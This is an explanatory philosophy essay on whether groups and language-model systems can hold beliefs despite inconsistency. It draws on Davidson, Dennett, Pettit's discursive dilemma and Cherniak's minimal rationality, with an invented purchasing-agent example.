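# How much inconsistency can a group or a language-model system carry and still have beliefs?

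## Why having beliefs requires some consistency, and how groups come to contradict themselves

People say that companies, courts and governments have beliefs and goals, much as they do of one another, and they talk about computer systems in a similar way. They might say that a bank expects a recession, or that a court holds that a contract was valid. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements are literally true or only shorthand for facts about individual people. Anyone who takes them literally has to deal with contradictions, because we expect anything that has beliefs to be consistent, and a group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Much the same can happen in a computer system that combines several AI models.

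Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the mental state of having some stance or opinion about a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Desires and intentions are propositional attitudes too. A person can believe that the shop is open, want it to be open, or intend to get there before it closes.

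### Interpretation and the assumption of rationality

According to interpretationism, an influential account, a system has the attitudes that best explain and predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is roughly rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an early statement of the idea behind this account in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he examined systems whose behaviour an observer can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance.

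The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants to drink tea, and goes to the kitchen. An observer who knows about the belief and the desire can predict that the person will go to the kitchen only by assuming that they will do what would satisfy the desire if the belief were true.

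Some versions of the view are stronger than others. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in the writings of Dennett and Donald Davidson the bold conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements of what a subject believes and what the subject does believe. He illustrates it with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what anyone believes and desires. List makes a weaker claim about groups. He argues that if social scientists cannot explain how firms and states behave without treating them as agents, we have a justification for thinking that they are agents, though further evidence could overturn it. There is no such justification for the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing about what they do.

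Random behaviour shows most clearly why having beliefs requires some rationality. Suppose a machine moves between a kitchen and a hall by the toss of a coin. One observer proposes that it believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants tea. Another proposes that it has the same belief but wants to avoid tea. Each proposal fits about half of the machine's moves, as does any other proposal of this kind, so the behaviour favours none of them. The better description is that the machine moves at random. For an interpretationist, there is then no further fact about what the machine believes.

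A contradiction causes a similar problem, but on fewer topics. If someone believes both that the tea is in the kitchen and that it is not, an observer cannot work out where that person will go for tea, but may still easily predict that the person will stop at red lights and pay the rent. So the interpretationist argument shows that a believer needs some consistency, but not how much. It leaves open the possibility that someone can contradict themselves on one topic and still have beliefs about others.

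### Consistency, closure and completeness

"Consistency" has a precise meaning, and two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it. One small set of sentences is enough to separate them. Imagine a hiking club that is considering a trip over a mountain pass to a hut:

- p: The pass is open.
- q: The hut has free beds.
- p and q: The pass is open and the hut has free beds.

These sentences and their negations make up the club's agenda, which is what theorists call the propositions someone has to judge.

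*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), a review of research on how groups combine their members' judgements, defines a set of claims as consistent if all of them could be true together. A hiker who believes that the pass is open and also believes that it is not open is explicitly inconsistent. A hiker who believes that the pass is open, believes that the hut has room, and denies that both are true is tacitly inconsistent, because any two of these claims could be true together but all three could not. For example, if the pass is open and the hut is full, the first belief and the denial are both true. List calls such a set minimally inconsistent, because removing any one claim leaves the rest consistent.

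Closure means holding every claim that follows logically from the claims one holds. A hiker who believes p and believes q, but has never put them together, is consistent but lacks closure, because the hiker doesn't hold "p and q". No finite thinker could achieve unrestricted closure, because every claim has endlessly many consequences. For example, "the pass is open" implies "the pass is open or the moon is made of cheese", and any other claim could follow the "or". Theorists therefore usually ask for closure only over an agenda, the set of claims under consideration.

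Completeness means having a judgement for or against every proposition under consideration. A hiker who believes p but has no opinion about the beds has incomplete judgements. Those judgements are still consistent, and they are closed over this small agenda because nothing else on it follows from p alone.

The three properties also constrain one another. Judgements that are both complete and consistent must have closure. If a claim followed from the rest but were missing, completeness would require the set to contain its negation, making the set inconsistent. Closure, in turn, makes inconsistency much worse. In standard logic, a claim follows from a set if the set together with the claim's negation is inconsistent. An inconsistent set stays inconsistent whatever is added, so every claim follows from it. A believer with one contradiction and perfect closure would therefore believe every claim.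 Real people who contradict themselves avoid this mainly because they leave most inferences undrawn.

*Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2022) extends consistency, completeness and closure from beliefs to any mixture of beliefs, desires, preferences and intentions. It defines a set of attitudes as consistent if adding attitudes could make it rational, and complete if removing some could. Suppose a hiker intends to sleep at the hut and believes that this requires booking a bed, but has not formed an intention to book. These attitudes don't conflict, but they lack closure because the intention to book is missing. A hiker who prefers the hut to a tent and also prefers the tent to the hut has inconsistent preferences, and adding further attitudes cannot make them rational.

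### What a group needs in order to be an agent

A group agent is a collective that has its own goals and representations and acts on them. List's 2021 paper gives three conditions for agency of any kind. The entity must have states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that motivate it, which serve as desires or goals. It must also be able to process these states and act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. The conditions are functionalist, meaning they concern what a state does, not what it is made of. Either a pattern of nerve cells or an entry in a committee's minutes could represent that the pass is open.

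The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, adds that the states must show what he calls rational unity. His examples fall under three standards:

- **Attitude to evidence.** A system that believes p and comes across evidence against p must tend to give up the belief.
- **Attitude to attitude.** A system that believes p and learns that if p then q must either come to believe q or give up one of its other beliefs.
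- **Attitude to action.** A system that desires some outcome, and believes that a certain action would bring it about, must tend to perform that action if other things are equal.

Pettit requires this only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions, so an occasional lapse does not disqualify anyone. Consistency belongs to the second standard, but failing to meet it also leads to failures of the third. For example, if a hiking club's records imply both that it should book the hut and that it should not, its secretary has no usable instruction.

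### Three consistent members, one inconsistent committee

Now suppose the hiking club leaves the decision to a committee of three, Ann, Ben and Cleo, who vote on each sentence separately. Voting "no" on a sentence means accepting its negation.

| | p: the pass is open | q: the hut has beds | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

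Ann thinks the pass is open and the hut has beds, so she accepts the conjunction. Ben thinks the pass is open but the hut is full, so he rejects it. Cleo also rejects it, because she thinks the hut has beds but the pass is closed. Each of them is consistent and complete. If the committee adopts the majority view on each sentence, it holds that the pass is open, that the hut has beds, and that these are not both true. This is the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected propositions can be inconsistent even though every voter is consistent.

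The group contradicts itself because a different pair of members makes up each majority. Ann and Ben accept p, Ann and Cleo accept q, and Ben and Cleo reject "p and q". Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, so consistent voters can never produce majorities for both p and not-p. But three majorities may have no member in common, as here. According to List's review, majority voting can produce such contradictions whenever the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. Most decisions that people have to justify with reasons involve such a set.

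List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, present essentially the same table but use a narrower notion of consistency, in which a set is inconsistent only if it contains both a claim and that claim's negation. By this definition the committee's votes are consistent but fail closure, meaning that they leave out a claim that follows from them. If the committee added that claim, "p and q", it would explicitly contradict the negation it has already accepted. The defect is the same under either description, but a secretary who searched the minutes only for a sentence and its negation would miss it. List and Pettit also prove that the problem extends well beyond majority voting to a large class of procedures that treat all members and all propositions alike.

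Legal scholars had found the pattern earlier, in courts with several judges. In an example due to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. Three judges split the way the hiking committee did. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on each of the two issues and draws the conclusion from the results. Pettit stresses that the court could in principle also keep the vote on liability and overrule the majority on one of the two issues, though legal practice ignores this option. The problem is called a "dilemma" because a group can either follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or secure consistency and sometimes overrule a majority.

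A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Pettit describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition gets two votes out of three, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice. If the company reasons from its votes on the conditions, it will conclude that the sacrifice is right. This is a difficulty for the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that ascribing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members, because none of the workers holds the belief.

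This can also happen when a group votes on issues at different times. In another of Pettit's cases, a political party decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending. Even if each member has a coherent budget in mind and no single vote is a mistake, the three majority votes can together commit the party to increasing both defence and other spending without raising taxes.

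Pettit allows that a group may sometimes choose to live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly. But he argues that a group could not do so as a general practice and remain an effective agent, because actions based on conflicting judgements cannot all advance the same purpose. This argument is persuasive for judgements that guide action, such as those about the party's budget, but much weaker for a contradiction between two old resolutions that nobody will ever act on. Pettit has also proposed a voting procedure that lets members catch and remove conflicts as they arise.

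### A system of language models

List's 2021 paper compares organised groups with artificial intelligence because, in both cases, entities other than individual humans may qualify as agents. He also notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have mostly examined how the agents interact, and have asked less often whether the whole system is an agent. That question also arises naturally for systems built from language models.

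A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. A language-model system consists of one or more such models run together on a task, with instructions, memory and tools. Often, a coordinating model divides the task into parts and gives each part to a subagent, which is a running instance of a model with its own instructions. Even if the subagents are all copies of the same model, they can produce conflicting statements because they may work from different text, such as a contract for one and a spreadsheet for another. Subagents write their findings in a shared store, which is a written memory, and read what others have written there, though a given subagent may read only a few entries. The coordinating model collects the results and decides what happens next.

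In an invented example, a system handles purchasing for a company. One subagent reads inspection reports and stores the sentence "supplier S passed its audit". Another reads the company's rules and stores "suppliers that passed are approved". A third checks a list of vendors and reports "S is not approved". The coordinating model must then place an order or hold it back.

The three sentences have the same structure as the hiking committee's votes: any two could be true together, but not all three. A search for a sentence and its exact negation would miss the conflict, because "S is approved" is never stated and only follows from the first two sentences. Removing any one of the three would restore consistency, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to remove. The audit report may be out of date, the rule may have an exception that the second subagent missed, or nobody may have updated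 the vendor list since the audit.

The committee's contradiction came from counting the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo, who each had an opinion on every sentence. The purchasing system's contradiction comes from the division of labour, since each subagent contributes a single sentence and nobody votes. The system also has no settled convention, like a committee's voting rules, for which sentences count as its own view. One could say that it believes S is approved, because its store implies this, or that it believes the opposite, because that is explicit in the latest report. An observer who takes the intentional stance will get opposite predictions about the order from these two readings, and may begin to doubt whether the system has any belief about S's approval at all.

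That doubt raises the question of how much contradiction of this sort a group or a language-model system can have and still have beliefs. Some philosophers say a believer must be fully coherent, with no inconsistencies and no relevant inferences missed, while Christopher Cherniak says it only has to make some of the useful inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies. If the conflict over supplier S does have to be resolved, someone or something must find it and decide which sentence to give up. Whether the subagents, the coordinating model or the people who run the system should do this is a separate question.

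## The demand for full coherence

An observer who can't predict whether the purchasing system will order from supplier S might just lack information about the system. Some philosophers suspect a deeper problem, that contradictory states may not be beliefs at all. The demand for full coherence is the most extreme form of this suspicion. The main arguments for it come from Donald Davidson, W. V. Quine and Dennett's early work, though it is doubtful that all three accepted the demand in full.

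### Davidson's comparison with measurement

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), compares ascribing attitudes to measuring lengths. Suppose someone compares rods a, b and c in pairs and finds that a is longer than b, b than c, and c than a. No numbers could record these results, because a would have to be longer than itself. The person might blame the test or suspect that the rods bend, but could not accept the results and still talk about the rods' lengths. Davidson adds that, given a few more assumptions about measurement, a single failure of this kind would rule out a consistent ranking of any object.

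In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), Davidson imagines someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, all at the same time. He doubts that we could say clearly what would convince us that anyone had such preferences, because he thinks a preference, like other attitudes, makes sense only "against a background of coherent attitudes".

A later essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), imagines a tenant who can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. The tenant prefers large to medium and medium to small, because each step up costs only a little more, but prefers small to large because that difference is too great. When all three are available, the tenant cannot follow the rule of choosing a house to which no other is preferable. Pressed by Davidson, the tenant answers that they prefer the small house to the large one only when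 the medium one is unavailable. That answer removes the cycle by changing what the preferences are. It also illustrates Davidson's point, since we understand the tenant better once we have found a consistent reading.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs, which Davidson identifies partly by their connections to one another. If someone wanted to stay dry but their belief never inclined them to take an umbrella, it would hardly be a belief that it is about to rain. If enough such connections are missing, we have no reason to say that the belief is about rain rather than something else. This is why a contradiction might mean that someone doesn't have the belief at all, whereas an ordinary mistake only makes the belief false.

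Measuring even one belief requires assumptions about many choices. Davidson borrows a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in which a person chooses between two bets. The first gives the person $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the second swaps the outcomes. Someone indifferent between them presumably thinks rain is as likely as not. But the method works only if the person would still be indifferent whatever the two outcomes were, and if their other choices fit the same pattern.

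Davidson had tested such patterns himself. Over several sessions, he and Merrill Carlsmith repeatedly asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options. They made the options too complicated for people to remember their earlier choices, and held back all payments until the end. Some people chose in cycles at first, but after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson treated the option each person chose most often from a pair as their real preference, almost no inconsistencies remained, even across all the sessions.

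This is good evidence that erratic choices can come from consistent preferences, but weaker evidence that preferences must be consistent, because an interpreter who treats every lapse as noise will find consistency almost anywhere. Cherniak (1981, *Minimal Rationality*) thinks the rule against cyclic preferences is false as a claim about people, who often speak and act in ways that inconsistent preferences explain best.

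### Translation, prediction and Dennett's challenge

Quine reached a similar view by thinking about translation. Someone translating an unknown language has to work out both what the speakers mean and what they believe from what they say and when they say it. Under Quine's principle of charity, the translator should prefer a reading on which the speakers make sense. Quine writes in *Word and Object* (1960) that "fair translation preserves logical laws", a phrase Cherniak quotes. A translation that has people constantly affirming contradictions is probably a bad one.

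Davidson gives the example of a man who says that he is and is not bald. A listener will naturally suppose that the man has thinning hair, or is using "bald" in two senses. Davidson holds that nothing the man said or did could justify taking him to believe a straightforward contradiction. This is convincing for short, obvious contradictions, but much less so for a conflict that emerges only after twenty steps of deduction, because each of the speaker's sentences could still be easy to translate. Charity therefore gives little support to the demand that a believer remove every inconsistency, however well hidden.

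Dennett argued that we can predict behaviour from beliefs only if we assume that the believer draws conclusions from them. Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We predict that it will go right, but only because we assume that it draws the obvious conclusion from what it sees. Without that assumption, we could not rule out its walking up to the cat. Dennett accepted that real believers are imperfect, but he thought that as their failures accumulate, their behaviour becomes harder to predict from their beliefs, until we do better to explain it by how they are built. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), he wrote that as apparent irrationality comes to light, "our grounds for ascribing any beliefs at all wanes".

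In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett asked what will "guide our choice" if we try "to fix minimum standards at something less than perfection". A believer could believe none of the consequences of a belief, all of them, or any of the countless selections in between. Dennett asked what reason there could be for calling one selection the right one for a particular person, for earthlings or for ten-year-old girls.

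This challenges lower standards, but it doesn't show that believers are perfect. Many useful concepts lack a sharp boundary. Some people are clearly bald, for example, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. But anyone who proposes a lower standard does need to explain which failures matter and why, and Cherniak replies that the psychology of the particular believer provides that explanation.

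### The argument from explosion

Classical logic seems to offer a more decisive argument for perfection. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, uses the standard name "explosion" for the property that anything follows from a contradiction. The purchasing system's store already implies that S is approved, and it also contains the sentence "S is not approved". Four short steps lead from there to an absurd conclusion:

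1. S is approved.
2. Therefore, S is approved or the warehouse is on fire.
3. S is not approved.
4. Therefore, the warehouse is on fire.

Each inference is valid in classical logic. Step 2 follows because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is true, and step 4 follows because step 3 rules out the first part. The same method would prove that the warehouse is not on fire, or that the company should cancel every order. If someone drew all these conclusions, ascribing beliefs to them would be useless for predicting what they would do, since they would have as much reason to do any one thing as any other.

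In classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, a principle called explosion. But storing contradictory sentences doesn't by itself make anyone believe everything they entail. A filing cabinet can hold two contradictory reports for decades without anyone drawing an unrelated conclusion from them. Explosion shows only that a thinker who believes everything its beliefs entail must be perfectly consistent to avoid believing every sentence, and no finite thinker believes everything its beliefs entail.

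Even a weaker form of closure causes trouble. Johnston considers the principle that someone who is aware of several of their beliefs, and aware that these entail a further claim, also believes that claim. A person who knowingly believed p and knowingly believed not-p would then believe the single claim "p and not-p", which Davidson thinks nobody can believe while appreciating its form. Davidson therefore has to limit closure. He denies that people always put their beliefs together, so he can allow that someone believes p and also believes not-p.

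### How strict Davidson was

Readers disagree about how much consistency Davidson required. Cherniak takes him to demand perfect consistency. Cherniak acknowledges that Davidson writes in *Psychology as Philosophy* of finding only "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in behaviour, belief and desire. But he thinks the rest of the discussion, especially the passage about preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, assumes that a believer never violates the norm.

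Johnston separates two strands in Davidson's work. Davidson's general account of interpretation, as he usually states it, requires only that a person's beliefs be mostly consistent. But he also holds, without exception, that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction and, on Johnston's reading, that nobody can hold contradictory beliefs while aware of all of them and of the conflict.

Davidson's other writings mostly support Johnston. *Mental Events* concedes that no simple theory of a person will make them fully consistent, truthful and good. In the essays on irrationality, Davidson says that intelligibility is "a matter of degree", and that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality. He gives an example from his own life. One afternoon in Princeton, he mistook his neighbour's house for his own and walked in. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he assumed that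 she was being kind and that his own wife had rearranged the furniture. He later judged that he had been in a state of inner inconsistency, because he had ignored his own standards for weighing explanations. He obviously didn't think that he had stopped having beliefs, and he explained more serious cases by supposing that a mind can be divided.

Davidson himself did not require full coherence. His comparison with length can make it look unavoidable, but he wrote that the case of preferences is "not as extreme" as that of measurement. He was stricter about contradictions that people recognise, and here Johnston disagrees with him. One of her cases, from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has just resolved to quit for the fourth time. The smoker's record is evidence that this attempt will fail too, but the decision to quit is a different kind of reason to expect success. Johnston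 argues that insisting on consistency can mean accusing someone of a worse fault, such as ignoring good evidence. If she is right, it will sometimes be more charitable to ascribe the contradiction.

### Language-model agents

A version of the demand has reappeared in work on language-model agents, which are language-model systems that act with some independence. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop treating these systems as normal agents. They say that we must be able to tell something apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same thing over time, both within a run and between runs, before we can credit it with plans or reasoning. They also require consistency, meaning that an agent should not be characterised by contradictory descriptions or inconsistent outputs, and that its actions should fit its intentions.

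Perrier and Bennett argue that the design of language models undermines these conditions. A model is stateless, so it begins each exchange with no record of earlier ones unless someone supplies their text again. It picks each piece of text partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. A small change in a question's wording can also lead to a very different reply. A shared store helps, but Perrier and Bennett regard it as just more text for the model to read, which the next output may contradict.

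Their consistency condition confuses inconsistency in what a system stores with inconsistency in an observer's description of it, which Davidson kept separate. An observer can consistently say that the purchasing system has stored both "S is approved" and "S is not approved". Observers would contradict themselves only by saying that the system had stored a sentence and had not stored it. Davidson makes the same point about a man who believes both that he is bald and that he is not. The second belief doesn't imply that he lacks the first. Contradictory outputs therefore need not stop anyone from identifying the system that produced them.

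The model is stateless, but the system around it may still have lasting states. Perrier and Bennett accept that corporations persist because of stable institutional practices, such as the law. A data store with settled rules for reading and updating it could help a language-model system persist in a similar way. They would reply that a language-model agent depends unusually heavily on how people describe it in its instructions, whereas a human being remains the same person under any description. This difference makes it harder to say whether tomorrow's purchasing system is the same agent as today's, but it doesn't show that there is no agent today.

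Randomness has to be considerable before it threatens belief. If the system is asked a hundred times, under the same conditions, whether S is approved and answers "yes" 97 times, an observer can reasonably ascribe a belief and treat the other answers as noise, much as Davidson did with his subjects' choices. If it answers "yes" 50 times, it is no better than the machine that moves by tossing a coin. Sensitivity to wording is more worrying, because a belief is an attitude to a proposition and not to a particular sentence. A system that reliably answered "yes" to "Is S approved?" and "no" to "Does S have approval?" would have no clear attitude to the proposition both questions are about. Researchers have to measure how often real systems behave like this.

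Perrier and Bennett largely agree. They call the extent of the damage mainly an empirical question, and recommend testing systems for stable identity before, during and after deployment. Their argument gives good reason to expect unreliability, which matters a great deal if a system places orders. It would show that a system has no agency only if the failures were so widespread that ascribing beliefs and goals to the system did not help predict what it did.

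### The verdict on supplier S

The purchasing system fails the demand for full coherence, because its audit report, approval rule and vendor list cannot all be true. One cycle of rods, each longer than the next, rules out a scale of length. If one contradiction likewise ruled out every belief, the system would have no beliefs even about suppliers whose records are in order. This is very hard to accept if the system handles those suppliers' orders just as an observer would predict.

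A defender of full coherence can more plausibly say that the system loses only its beliefs about supplier S. Davidson's own view would allow conflicting beliefs about S as long as nothing had brought the three sentences together, but not once the coordinating model had read them all and recognised the conflict. Full coherence rules out conflicting beliefs in either case. On this view, the system has no belief about whether S is approved until someone or something gives up one of the sentences, so if it orders from S before then, it is not acting on a belief that S is approved.

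## Cherniak's minimal rationality

Cherniak starts from the fact that people successfully predict one another all the time by ascribing beliefs. Everyone contradicts themselves somewhere, so if one contradiction were enough to take away someone's beliefs, nobody would have any. In one of Cherniak's examples of successful prediction, Sherlock Holmes wants to find out where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he knew that the opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it. He didn't have to assume that the opponent's other beliefs were all consistent.

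Cherniak asks how rational someone has to be for predictions like this to work. He proposes a set of conditions that require some rationality but not perfect rationality.

### Between no standard and a perfect one

The most permissive theory Cherniak considers holds that people believe all and only the statements they would affirm. Bertrand Russell proposed a version in which believing something means having it in mind with a feeling of assent. On such a theory, a man could affirm that the house is on fire, that fire kills and that he wants to live, then stay in his armchair, and we would have no reason to doubt that he believed all three. We could predict what he would say when asked, but almost nothing else.

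Many philosophers and economists have gone to the other extreme and assumed that a believer performs every action that, according to its own beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. Cherniak calls such actions "apparently appropriate". Running away from an imaginary fire is apparently appropriate for someone who believes the fire is real. No human being performs every apparently appropriate action. People are forgetful and careless, but they also have limited memory and time. Cherniak calls these limits the "finitary predicament". Even a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would be in the same predicament.

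Cherniak then argues by elimination that believers must meet a standard of rationality somewhere between none and perfection. We do predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires. If believers had to meet no standard, we could not do this, because every action would be equally likely whatever they believed. Nor could we do it if the standard were perfection, because nobody would count as a believer. His general condition is that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions.

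Cherniak argues that on hard problems the ideal of perfect rationality isn't even roughly true of people. An economist might defend the ideal as a useful approximation, like the ideal gas laws that physicists use to predict the behaviour of real gases, but Cherniak thinks this comparison is too generous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and when he was writing nobody had derived it from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. An ideally rational agent who accepted those axioms and had a use for the answer would have worked it out. On tasks this hard, people may do no better than chance at finding the best action. Cherniak says that the ideal's relation to human beings is often more like the relation of phlogiston theory, a discarded account of burning, to actual gases. The approximation does work for easy problems, such as whether to leave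 a burning house, but Cherniak suggests that the economist is then relying on an unstated sense of which conclusions people find easy to reach.

The general condition is too weak, because random behaviour would satisfy it. Given enough time, the machine that tosses a coin to choose between kitchen and hall would do some things that suit a desire for tea and some that suit a desire to avoid it, so it would qualify as having almost any beliefs and desires. Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", which means the agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The machine fails this requirement because about half of its moves take it away from the tea.

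The condition also concerns what an agent would do in other circumstances. Even if the coin happened to send the machine to the kitchen ten times in a row, the machine would not want tea, because it would have made the same moves if the tea had been in the hall.

### Choosing inferences and carrying them out

Someone who never drew conclusions from their beliefs could not act on them. Cherniak imagines a person below a dam who believes that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining, but who never concludes that the dam will break. If this person runs away, they do so on a whim, not because of those two beliefs. The general condition therefore leads to a minimal inference condition, under which a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. These are inferences whose conclusions follow and which, from the believer's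 point of view, would help in choosing what to do.

Meeting this condition takes two abilities. The first is choosing inferences that are worth attempting. Someone who infers from "it is raining" that it is raining and it is raining, then adds a third copy and a fourth, makes no logical mistakes but never learns anything useful. Cherniak says such a creature cannot have beliefs. The second ability is completing some of the inferences one attempts. Someone who lacks it could keep asking the right question, such as whether the dam will break, and never answer it.

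In practice, the two abilities depend on each other. Working out which question is worth asking takes some reasoning, and a long proof requires good choices about what to prove along the way. But people cannot choose every inference by reasoning about it, because they would first have to choose that piece of reasoning, and so on without end. Cherniak thinks that learned habits and natural selection determine most of these choices without any reasoning. It also makes sense to limit how carefully one chooses, because the person below the dam could run out of time while deciding which conclusion to draw first.

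### Removing some inconsistencies

Cherniak's minimal consistency condition has the same form. If inconsistencies arose in an agent's beliefs, the agent would eliminate some of them, but not necessarily all. Without any such condition, an observer could never expect a belief to lead to an action, because the agent might have a conflicting belief and act on that one instead.

The condition applies to tacit inconsistencies as well as explicit ones. An agent might avoid believing both p and not-p but still believe p, believe that if p then q, and believe not-q. An observer would then have no better idea of how the agent will act where q matters than if the contradiction were explicit. The purchasing system's three sentences about supplier S have this form, so the condition covers them.

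Cherniak gives three reasons for not requiring believers to remove every inconsistency. First, we don't stop ascribing beliefs to people when we catch them in one inconsistency. Second, if we did, we could no longer predict human behaviour from beliefs at all. Third, a person who tried to become perfectly consistent would usually be acting irrationally, because they would have better things to do with their time. He allows that a creature that was extremely cautious about acquiring beliefs might stay consistent without being a brilliant logician, but people are not that cautious.

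### What it costs to check

One way to test whether several sentences are consistent is to write out a truth table. The purchasing system's sentences about S are built from two basic claims, that S passed its audit and that S is approved. These claims are logically independent, meaning that the truth or falsity of one settles nothing about the other. Each can be true or false, so there are four possibilities:

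| S passed | S is approved | "S passed its audit" | "If S passed, S is approved" | "S is not approved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | false |
| yes | no | true | false | true |
| no | yes | false | true | false |
| no | no | false | true | true |

No row makes all three sentences true, so the table exposes the inconsistency.

With n independent claims, the table needs 2ⁿ rows, since each new claim doubles the number of possibilities. Ten claims need 1,024 rows and twenty need just over a million. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak imagines an ideal computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. He calculates that even if it ran for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 independent claims. Cherniak (1988) repeats the calculation in *Undebuggability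 and Cognitive Science*.

The arithmetic is easy to confirm. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could check about 1.83 × 10⁴¹ rows. That is just enough for a table for 137 claims, which has about 1.74 × 10⁴¹ rows, but not for 138 claims, which would need twice as many. Changing the assumptions makes little difference. With a more recent estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, even 137 claims would be too many, and a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more. By comparison, Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind contains 2.3 million "cognitive elements", most of them memories of particular events.

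This calculation is easy to overstate, because nobody has to test all the claims in one truth table. If 138 claims fall into thirteen groups of ten and one of eight, and no belief connects claims from different groups, separate tables need only 13,568 rows in total. Programs called SAT solvers can often quickly test sentences built from thousands of basic claims. No known method seems to be fast in every case. Such a method would exist only if two classes of problems, P and NP, were the same. Thagard (1993) reported in *Computational Tractability and Conceptual Coherence* that most computer scientists believed they were different, although nobody had proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* still lists the question as open.

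Truth tables also only handle sentences built with words like "and", "or", "not" and "if". For sentences that use "all" and "some" as well, the logician Alonzo Church proved that no general method can decide whether one sentence follows from others. So while a believer may be able to check many particular sets of beliefs, no finite believer could guarantee to find every inconsistency in whatever it might come to believe.

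### Which failures count

Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of any standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak replies that the psychology of the particular believer guides it, and that everyday observers already know much of this psychology.

Cherniak's account includes what he calls a theory of feasible inferences, which ranks inferences by how hard the believer finds them. Most people can easily get from "if it rains, the match is off" to "if the match is on, it isn't raining". Fewer would quickly see that "there is someone such that, if they dance, everyone sings" implies "if everyone dances, everyone sings". Both inferences are valid, but missing the first is much stronger evidence that someone doesn't have the belief it starts from. Failing to make an inference that would take longer than the remaining life of the universe is no evidence at all. Dennett thought that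 our grounds for ascribing beliefs to someone weaken as we discover their irrationality. Cherniak denies that failures of that last kind weaken those grounds, provided the person makes enough of the easier inferences.

The ranking need not be the same for every believer. Cherniak argues in *Feasible Inferences* (1981) that a rational agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular inference is required. Evnine objects in *The Universality of Logic* (2001) that this would permit a creature whose ranking is the reverse of ours, which could do advanced logic but never infer "A" from "A and B". He argues that any creature able to grasp theories must have a concept of "and" and use it in the ordinary way, which includes making this inference. He gives similar arguments for "or", "if" and "not".

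Evnine's conclusion is conditional, because he doesn't try to prove that every rational creature must be able to grasp theories. Still, it is hard to see how an agent could use "the bridge is out and the road is icy" if it could never conclude that the bridge is out. If he is right, the minimum includes a few compulsory inferences. That would not bring back the demand for perfect rationality, since they are all easy for us.

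### Beliefs in mind and beliefs in storage

The difficulty of an inference also depends on whether the relevant beliefs come to mind together. Cherniak imagines a trumpeter whose landlord hates the noise. If the man has in mind both that his playing annoys the landlord and that he is playing now, he will almost certainly conclude that he is annoying the landlord. But he may keep playing without drawing that conclusion if he isn't thinking about the first belief, even though he still holds it.

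Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) develops this point with a standard psychological model of memory. Short-term memory holds about six meaningful items, such as randomly chosen words, while long-term memory has no practical limit. Beliefs in short-term memory are active, so a person can compare them, draw conclusions from them and act on them. Beliefs in long-term memory are largely inactive until the person recalls them.

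This explains some very obvious mistakes. Jones proves at one stage of a long derivation that a = b, and at another that b = c, but later cannot work out whether a = c. He would assent to either result if asked, but he isn't thinking about both at once. In another case, Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he looks inside by the light of a match. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. But he never puts the two beliefs together, because in his memory he has filed the match under ways of giving light and not under ways of starting fires.

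Some philosophers would rather say that Smith, at the fatal moment, doesn't believe that the match could ignite anything. Cherniak answers that they would have to say the same whenever anyone overlooks something they know. Someone who sometimes acts on a belief and sometimes forgets it would then be repeatedly changing their mind. A lasting belief that doesn't always come to mind explains the same behaviour better.

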